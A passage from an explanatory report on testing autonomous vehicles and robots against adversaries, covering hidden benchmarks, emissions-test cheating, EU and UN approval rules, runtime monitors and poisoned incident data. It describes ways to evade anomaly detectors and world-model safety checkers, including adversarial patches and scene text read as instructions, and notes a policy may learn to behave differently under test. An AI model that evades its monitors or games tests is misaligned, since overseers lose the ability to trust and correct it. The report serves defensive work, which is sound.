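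NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a driving competition, uses several of these precautions. Teams submit a driving policy that works from camera images, and the organizers run it on private scenarios. KE:SAI, one of the organizers, says that the test suite covers thousands of scenes from Europe, Asia and the United States. The organizers withhold these test scenes, but the simulator that renders them is open, and teams get public scenes to practise on.

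Since the competition reopened in September, each team has been limited to three official submissions per calendar month, shared across two tracks. A team that used all its submissions on the track that closed on 16 November could make at most nine. Unused submissions don't carry over, and a submission counts even if the evaluation crashes. NVIDIA also bans teams from coordinating their submissions and reviews registrations for duplicate accounts. Without these checks, a group could register ten teams and make ten times as many submissions.

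According to Hugging Face's dataset card *AlpaSim E2E Challenge 2026* (2026), the evaluation blocks outgoing network connections and gives the policy a read-only file system, apart from a small temporary space. A policy therefore can't send the hidden scenes back to its developers.

The same card shows how easily test scenes can become public. It describes about 456 gigabytes of scenes from a set named navtest as official evaluation assets, and anyone can download them. NVIDIA later described navtest as a public development suite and used a private dataset for the official nuPlan track. Scores on the public set should therefore count as practice.

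Hidden tests can also contain mistakes that participants find hard to diagnose. In October, the organizers fixed an error that had wrongly failed some policies for leaving their corridor, then re-evaluated the existing submissions. They had earlier found that the evaluation of one track wasn't checking whether cars left the road. Public practice scenes let teams look for scoring faults without seeing the private scenes.

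The organizers also planned extra runs for the leading teams to reduce the effect of chance. Extra runs on the same scenes would average out randomness in the simulator, but only fresh scenes can correct for a policy that suits the original ones. A tester who expects many submissions can set aside one group of scenarios for the final decision and use it once.

AlpaSim's scenes derive from recorded driving, so a high score is evidence of how a model handles ordinary traffic, but little evidence of how it handles a driver who is trying to cause a crash. AlpaSim therefore wouldn't be a security test even if the withheld scenes stayed completely secret.

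### Car emissions tests

A developer who knows a test in detail can design a product that performs well only during that test, as happened with car emissions. For decades, regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

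The laboratory test had not revealed the excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with measuring equipment on board, and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, made by a different company, generally stayed within it. Volkswagen's software could not detect the road test because the route and traffic did not follow a published schedule.

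Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the American agency told manufacturers that it might test cars under any driving conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. It did not publish the new tests. The European Union added on-road tests for new models in 2017. The EU rules set limits on conditions such as temperature, trip length and the mix of urban and motorway driving, but the exact trip varies.

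Making the test less predictable also made it less precise. On-road measurements vary more than laboratory ones, and the EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. It later reduced that to 1.43 times. Manufacturers also know the boundaries of the on-road tests, so a car could still perform worse outside them.

Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a trained policy could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If a developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on a test track with foam pedestrians, that version may have learned to stop for foam pedestrians in particular. Testers can check for this by varying the dummies, the track and the lighting, and by comparing the results with those from real roads.

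### European Union rules

The EU has the most detailed binding rules on tests for driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) remains in force, with amendments that took effect in March 2026. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and automated valet parking. A national type-approval authority must approve the driving system before a manufacturer can sell such a vehicle.

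The regulation publishes a minimum list of scenarios, which includes lane changes, roadworks, pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles cutting in. The authority then chooses the combinations of speed, position, road curvature and other parameters, which are not published. It can also demand further scenarios from the conditions in which the manufacturer says the system works. The testing provisions don't require the authority to keep its choices secret before the test, so how much the manufacturer learns in advance depends on the authority. Guidance from the Commission's research centre (JRC, 2025) is meant to make authorities' testing more consistent across the EU.

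The published list of required tests exposes some gaps in training. In one test, the vehicle in front brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more, but cars in Gigaflow never brake harder than 5. Gigaflow also has no roadworks, so a policy trained only there would first encounter roadworks and braking this hard during approval. A developer can find such gaps by reading the regulation and then fix them, but an opponent can read the same list and concentrate on what it leaves out.

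Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but they can't get approval with simulation alone. The authority has to carry out or witness physical tests. For any simulator used in this way, the regulation requires the manufacturer to:

- justify its assumptions and explain how they limit what the simulator can show;
- show that the simulator agrees closely enough with physical tests;
- search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic;
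- find out which settings affect the results most;
- estimate the remaining uncertainty, adding a safety margin where necessary.

This is close to the assumption list described earlier, and a tester could reuse much of it. But the requirements apply to simulators that provide evidence for approval, not to those that only train the model. A manufacturer could train a policy in a crude simulator without having to justify what the simulator omits, provided it tested the policy in a better one. That is sensible if the two simulators are independent. If they share maps or models of other drivers, the test may have the same gaps as the training.

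The authority can examine the documents and run physical tests of the complete simulation tool, but the European Commission does not allow it to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with the authority's own.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds requirements for valet parking. Until now, the EU has limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and the Commission plans to lift that limit for valet parking first. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a published list, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can require more scenarios. The system must avoid every collision with anyone who cuts in or crosses its path, a much stricter standard than for faster vehicles. This is easier in a car park, where the maximum permitted speed is 30 km/h, but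 a collision could still be unavoidable if a person steps out close enough to the car.

### United Nations rules

The United Nations is preparing rules that many more countries would apply. UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum had adopted them, and that they require simulators and other test environments to meet strict criteria for credibility. The version for countries that use type approval, numbered Regulation 185, is not yet in force as of early December 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by 30 January 2027. The secretary of the working party that drafted it told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reported.

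The UN draft relies less on a fixed list of tests than the EU regulation does. In March, one of the drafting group's chairs explained that the draft gives more weight to the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles on the road than to strict test methods, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer makes it and chooses most of the scenarios used to support it.

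An assessor then runs confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. Guidance that the European Commission proposed in April would let the assessor derive these tests from the system description and the claims in the safety case. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the tests could be run in simulation and could go beyond the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. For example, an assessor could test the car in snow, even if the manufacturer had excluded snow from those conditions, to see whether the car recognizes it and stops safely.

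Other proposals would tell the manufacturer more about the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed that an assessor who notices a missing scenario should describe it to the manufacturer and request more evidence under protocols they both agree on. This helps fill the gap, but it reveals a scenario that could have been used as a hidden test. Under a proposal from the summer, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor would give the manufacturer the results of failed tests. The manufacturer would repeat the same tests, then either fix the problem or discuss why the results differ.

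Repeating the test, as AlpaSim's organizers did, is a fair way to find out whether the assessor made a mistake. But once the manufacturer has seen the scenario, passing it no longer shows that the repair works more generally. An assessor should therefore check the repair on variations the manufacturer hasn't seen. These proposals are interpretations, not law. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document on the agenda of the UN forum's November session.

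The drafting group is still working on testing, and in October it reviewed plans for a second phase that includes the credibility of test environments, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). At the same meeting, Japan proposed examining whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need their own rules, because it is hard to see how they make decisions or reproduce their failures. Britain pointed out that some requirements in the draft have no provision for assessing them.

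### The United States and China

The United States has not made the UN rules binding. It belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, under which the UN forum also adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety agency NHTSA, each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. If a country decides it can't, it must tell the forum why.

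American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking prior approval, so they choose their own test scenarios unless a state imposes conditions. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on testing methods. GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the close of public comments, so final guidance is unlikely before then. In the meantime, a buyer or insurer who wants a test on withheld scenarios has to arrange one by contract.

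China has approved vehicles through a pilot scheme that four ministries launched in November 2023. The manufacturer drafts the test plan, two ministries confirm it, and local authorities supervise the testing. China is also preparing national rules. In January, its representative told the UN working party that these rules were based on the draft global regulation but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. If the rules follow the UN approach to testing, the manufacturer will supply most of the scenarios and an assessor will check a sample.

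### Where an opponent fits into the rules

Most of these rules concern accidents. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show that its vehicle is no riskier than a human driver, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall comparison gives almost no weight to a state that arises once in 10 million trips, even if someone could create it every day. The comparison for each scenario could reveal the problem only if the manufacturer or the authority lists that scenario.

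The European Commission requires the manufacturer's safety analysis to cover foreseeable misuse by other road users, deliberate tampering with the driving system, and cyberattacks. A driver who repeatedly brakes in front of a robotaxi arguably falls under misuse. The mandatory tests include hard braking and dangerous cut-ins, but not a driver who watches how the car reacts and adjusts the next move to make it crash. An authority has the power to demand extra scenarios and could use it to test the car against such a driver, within the conditions the manufacturer has declared. It could take the scenario from the assumption list, let a red team choose the timing, and keep the details secret until the day of the test.

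## Handling unfamiliar inputs after deployment

No test covers every situation, so a deployed machine needs protection against inputs that its training missed. A developer can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, compare the outputs of several models, or install a runtime monitor. A runtime monitor is a separate check on the deployed model that triggers a fallback, such as stopping, when something looks wrong. These defences catch many accidental failures, but an opponent can study and exploit them too.

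### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A common type of detector compares each new input with the training data. The developer runs the training images through the model, records the features (internal numbers) the model computes from each one, and fits a statistical distribution to them. After deployment, the detector measures how far a new image's features are from that distribution and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

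The developer can set the threshold using normal runs alone. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which studies two-armed robots, takes the highest score from each normal run and chooses a threshold that only a small share of runs, such as 5%, exceed. This guarantees the false-alarm rate only while conditions match those of the normal runs, so worn hardware or a drifting sensor can invalidate the guarantee. This method also doesn't limit how many attacks the detector misses.

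Other detectors check one specific fact. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that many of the patches that make robot arms fail, including VLA-Hijack, distort the model's information about where its own arm is. A picture in the camera's view can't change the readings from the sensors in the robot's joints, so their detector compares the two:

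1. Use the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image.
2. Divide the image into small squares and score how closely the features of each one resemble the arm rather than the background.
3. Measure how far the arm-like squares are from where the arm should be.
4. Raise an alarm if this distance exceeds the threshold.

The team set the threshold without using any attacks, by adding random noise patches to clean images and keeping the false-alarm rate on those images below 5%. In simulation, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for another robot model, π₀, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. On a real arm, an attack patch reduced successful trials from 19 to 5 out of 20. The detector flagged all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed 16 of them when the system blocked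 out the suspicious parts of the image.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured this trade-off for a monitor meant to flag when a car's lidar system has missed a road user ahead. The test used ordinary recorded drives with no attacks, but an opponent who hid an object from the lidar would cause the same kind of failure. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

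| Failures caught | Failures missed | False-alarm rate on the other frames | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 23.9% | about 1,220 |
| 80% | 184 | 50.2% | about 2,560 |
| 90% | 92 | 64.2% | about 3,270 |
| 95% | 46 | 75.9% | about 3,870 |
| 99% | 9 | 92–95% | about 4,700–4,800 |

The recordings have two frames a second, so even the false-alarm rate in the first row works out to roughly one every two seconds. A car that stopped at each one would be useless. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a source of extra information that needs little computation, and they don't propose relying on it alone.

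Wang and colleagues' detector does much better, but its 1.7% false-alarm rate would still produce a false alarm about every 12 seconds at five frames a second. Their system can tolerate this because its response to an alarm is mild. With the defence on, OpenVLA's success rate on clean tasks changed by at most three percentage points.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. If one frame in a million contained an attack, a detector with the OpenVLA rates would raise about 17,000 false alarms for every real one. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes some false ones but delays the response. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same trade-off for software that predicts how other road users will move. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more alarms takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h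 travels nearly 6 metres.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If *q* is the probability that the situation is dangerous, stopping is worthwhile when

*q* × (cost of a crash) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of a needless stop),

assuming that stopping prevents the crash. If a crash costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop on a quiet street, the car should stop whenever *q* is above about 0.1%. On a motorway, where a stationary car is itself a hazard, a needless stop might cost 50 times as much as on the quiet street, which raises the cut-off to about 5%. A developer may therefore need different thresholds for different roads.

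### Inputs that look familiar but are dangerous

Detectors usually perform worse against attackers who know about them. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images so heavily that people could barely recognize them, although an image classifier still gave them their original labels. A feature-distance detector flagged every image, while two detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none. Borji then altered the images in a way that also kept their features close to those of normal images. The feature-distance detector flagged none of the new images, and the classifier still gave the original label at least 99% of the time. The new images also evaded another feature-distance detector fitted to different data, so an attacker may only need to know what type of detector the developer uses.

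These were digital changes to small pictures, which are easier to control than a street scene. But some attacks on driving systems resemble normal inputs even when they aren't designed to evade a detector. *AD²* (2026) applied three kinds of attack to camera images from the CARLA simulator. Images blurred by one attack were easy to separate from normal ones, but images altered by the other two were not.

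Wang and colleagues also attacked their own detector, using patches designed to evade it. The better a patch evaded detection, the less it disrupted the robot, until it did little more harm than random noise. The detector probably held up because the attacker could not alter the joint readings. However, they tested this with only one type of attack on one set of tasks. They also acknowledge that the detector can't catch an attack that misleads the model about an object without affecting the model's information about the arm. The detector might therefore miss the patterned objects that drew a gripper away from its target in the earlier experiment.

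Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless, as the randomly moving opponents in the humanoid games mostly were. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, 2025) therefore proposes monitoring for danger directly. Its monitor for racing cars predicts the vehicles' paths and raises an alarm if it predicts a collision. Such a monitor could catch a familiar-looking car that brakes at the wrong moment, if it predicts the braking in time.

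### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) controls a laboratory robot with the average of the copies' chosen actions and uses the variance of those actions to measure uncertainty. For example, if three copies choose speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, the average is 1.0 and the variance is small. Speeds of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 have the same average but 64 times the variance.

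This fails when all the copies have the same blind spot. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested three copies of a world model that predicts how a block moves when a robot pushes it. The training data came from a simulator whose developers had attached the friction setting to the wrong part of the physics code, so there was no friction between the pusher and the block.

When Khan and Šiljak made the simulated floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement between the copies fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. An opponent could therefore trigger this alarm by changing the lighting.

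The copies had learned to rely on the pusher's own speed and to ignore how the block responded to a push, which would reveal a change in friction. Training more copies in the same way would not fix this. Comparing each prediction with what the camera recorded one step later worked better. This prediction error doubled on the slippery floor and rose to five times its normal level after a sudden shove. However, the error can be measured only after the robot has acted, so the robot needs to move slowly enough for a late warning to be useful. The experiment covered one task in simulation, and other kinds of world model may behave differently.

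### Conservative physical limits

A runtime monitor can enforce fixed limits whatever the policy decides. For example, it can keep a car slow enough to stop within the clear road ahead. If the clear distance is *d* and the car can decelerate at *a*, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*), ignoring reaction time. With 30 metres of clear road, that speed is 56 km/h for braking at 4 metres per second squared, 39 km/h at 2 and 28 km/h at 1. This limit works even if the policy has never trained on snow, provided the developer assumes weak enough braking. The drawback is that the car drives slowly whenever the road might be slippery.

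The safety of the speed limit depends on how accurately the sensors measure the clear distance. Suppose the monitor allows 39 km/h on snow because the sensors report 30 metres of clear road, but an obstacle is 20 metres away. Even if the car braked at once, it would hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h. *GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses the general problem that small changes to a sensor reading can push a machine past its safety limits unless its safety filter is designed for such attacks.

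*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) demonstrated such a failure on a real autonomous vehicle, using malware hidden in its lidar. When the malware erased a real obstacle from the lidar data, the vehicle hit the obstacle despite also having cameras. A safer monitor would use several sensors that a single attack is unlikely to affect all at once, and act on the shortest distance that any of them measures. But an opponent could then stop the vehicle by faking a nearby object on just one sensor.

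### World models as safety checkers

Fixed limits are harder to write for a robot that handles many kinds of objects, so some developers use a world model as the checker. It predicts the result of each action the policy proposes, and the robot acts only if the prediction breaks no safety rule. Liu and colleagues describe four ways an opponent could make the checker approve a dangerous action:

- alter the checker's view of the current scene, for example by hiding an obstacle;
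- exploit or corrupt its predictions, for example with a surface more slippery than the model expects;
- change the rules it applies, for example with text in the scene that a language model treats as an instruction;
- make it overconfident in conditions it has not learned.

The main example is a robot arm on a mobile base. An opponent puts a specially designed sticker near a glass door, and the robot's policy proposes moving towards an object on the other side. Because of the sticker, the checker's picture of the scene doesn't include the door. The checker therefore predicts that the next three seconds are free of obstacles and approves the movement, and the robot drives into the glass. This can happen even if there is nothing wrong with the checker's rules or how it makes predictions.

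The example is hypothetical, but the problem is plausible wherever the policy and the checker use the same camera. A second world model using the same images could make the same mistake. An ultrasonic distance sensor would help more, because it can detect glass and is almost unaffected by a printed sticker.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring how often actions the checker predicted to be safe turn out to be unsafe. In their July 2026 survey, they found no public benchmark that reports this rate. None provides the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the actual outcome for every action, all of which are needed to calculate it.

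A tester who reports this rate should say what it is a percentage of. Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and the checker approves 9,500, including 20 unsafe ones. Only 0.2% of the approved actions are unsafe, but the checker has approved 20% of the unsafe actions. If an opponent can make the policy propose unsafe actions more often, the second figure is more informative. A checker that blocked everything would approve no unsafe actions, so the tester also needs the rate of false blocks. In this example, the checker blocked 420 of the 9,900 safe actions, or 4.2%. The robot never carries out blocked actions, so the tester has to estimate their outcomes in a simulator, which doesn't fully match the real world.

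### Traffic cones and the freeway closure

When a driverless car can't continue safely, its usual fallback is to slow down, pull over or stop, and turn on its hazard lights. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. An opponent can block a road by triggering this fallback.

In 2023, activists in San Francisco used traffic cones to immobilize driverless cars. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a report by NPR, describes members of a group called Safe Street Rebel placing a cone on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi. Its lights flashed and it did not move. The group expected a car to remain stuck until someone removed the cone, and had done this dozens of times in a few months. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group also posted a video showing how to do it. In another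 post, reproduced in KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, the group mocked the robotaxi company Cruise after two of its cars stalled at opposite ends of a block and trapped other drivers. The post did not say what had stopped the cars.

The activists didn't need to know anything about how the cars were trained. Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered NPR's questions about why the cones stopped the cars. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* produced similar effects with malware, which forced an emergency stop by causing a lidar error and made the vehicle abandon its mission by adding a fake object.

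Stopping can do serious harm even when nobody intends it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 incident in San Francisco in which about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked streets, and one in Austin in which a driverless car obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. An opponent could make a car stop where and when it would do the most damage.

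Waymo had the reverse problem in November 2026, and no opponent was involved. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Long Beach Post. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" and similar incidents in May. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the state's order to 11 November.

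In 2023, cars stayed stopped when they could have moved safely once someone removed the cone. In 2026, they drove into places they should have stayed out of. Making a car more willing to stop might prevent the 2026 problem but would make the 2023 one worse, so a single threshold is unlikely to fix both. Neither company has published enough to show whether a threshold was the cause.

A developer can reduce the damage by giving the car several fallbacks, such as slowing down, leaving the traffic lane or asking a remote operator for help, so that it comes to a full stop in the lane only as a last resort. The red team should try to trigger each fallback and record how much effort it took and how long the car blocked the road.

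### Bomber tyres and the update cycle

Opponents can also change their methods after a defender adapts. In 2023, Russia began covering bombers at an air base with car tyres, which are cheap, ordinary objects like the cardboard box that Marines used to hide from DARPA's detector. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognize an aircraft from above (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). Moore gave no figures, and the tyres' effect in combat remains unproven.

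Moore's main concern was how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model to recognize aircraft covered in tyres takes six months, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day.

Suppose each new disguise works until the defender retrains the model, and then stops working completely. If the opponent changes disguise every *T* days and the defender takes *D* days to respond, the model is effective for a share 1 − *D*/*T* of the time, or never if *D* is longer than *T*. A defender who needs 180 days is never protected against an opponent who changes disguise every month. Cutting the response to 10 days would protect the defender two-thirds of the time, but would still be too slow against daily changes.

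Those days have to cover collecting and labelling examples, retraining, and retesting. Retraining need not be the slowest step. The Tartu driving policy trained in eight to ten days, but the tests have to be repeated after any retraining. Skipping them would save time but could leave a worse fault undetected.

The defender can also make each change harder for the opponent. Training on many kinds of covering may help, although the Go programs generalized poorly to new variations. Adding a different type of sensor may force the opponent to buy equipment instead of moving tyres. In civilian use, the quickest response is often to restrict where the machine operates. California's order came six days after the cars entered the closure, probably much sooner than Waymo could have retrained and retested its software.

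### Feeding incidents back into the simulator

Moore wants military users to label new images themselves and send them back for retraining. This would shorten the update cycle, but an opponent could exploit it by staging incidents or sending in false reports. Liu and colleagues warn that a malicious correction could teach a robot to treat a blocked action as safe or a restricted area as open. They recommend keeping operating logs, human corrections and simulated data separate from trusted validation records until someone has checked them.

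For example, activists could put cones on hundreds of cars until the developer trained the cars to ignore cones. The cars might then drive into real roadworks. The following procedure reduces that risk, as well as the risk of poisoned training data:

1. Store each incident's original recordings where nobody can alter them, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Compare them with independent evidence, such as other sensors, another vehicle's recordings or the road authority's records.
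3. Group reports that share a place, a date or a source, and limit the influence of each group. If 50 staged incidents join 200 genuine ones and all count equally, they make up 20% of the new material. If the 50 count as one, they make up 0.5%.
4. Have someone who wasn't involved in the incident decide what the machine should have done. Don't treat what it actually did as the correct answer.
5. Rebuild the incident in the simulator from its physical facts, such as positions, speeds and road surface, without copying the original images. This keeps out any hidden pattern in the recordings.
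6. Generate variations, including similar situations that call for the opposite response. For a cone on the bonnet, include cones that close a lane.
7. Retrain the model, then test it on withheld scenarios that don't come from incident reports. Check that it still handles everything the old version handled.
8. Have the red team train a new attack against the updated model. Release the update to a few machines first, and keep the old version ready in case it fails.

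Step 5 relies on an engineer working out which facts mattered. If the cause was something in the image, such as an adversarial patch, the rebuilt scenario will leave it out, and the developer has to recreate it separately under controlled conditions. The procedure may take weeks, so if the incident was dangerous and easy to repeat, the developer should restrict the machine's operation in the meantime.
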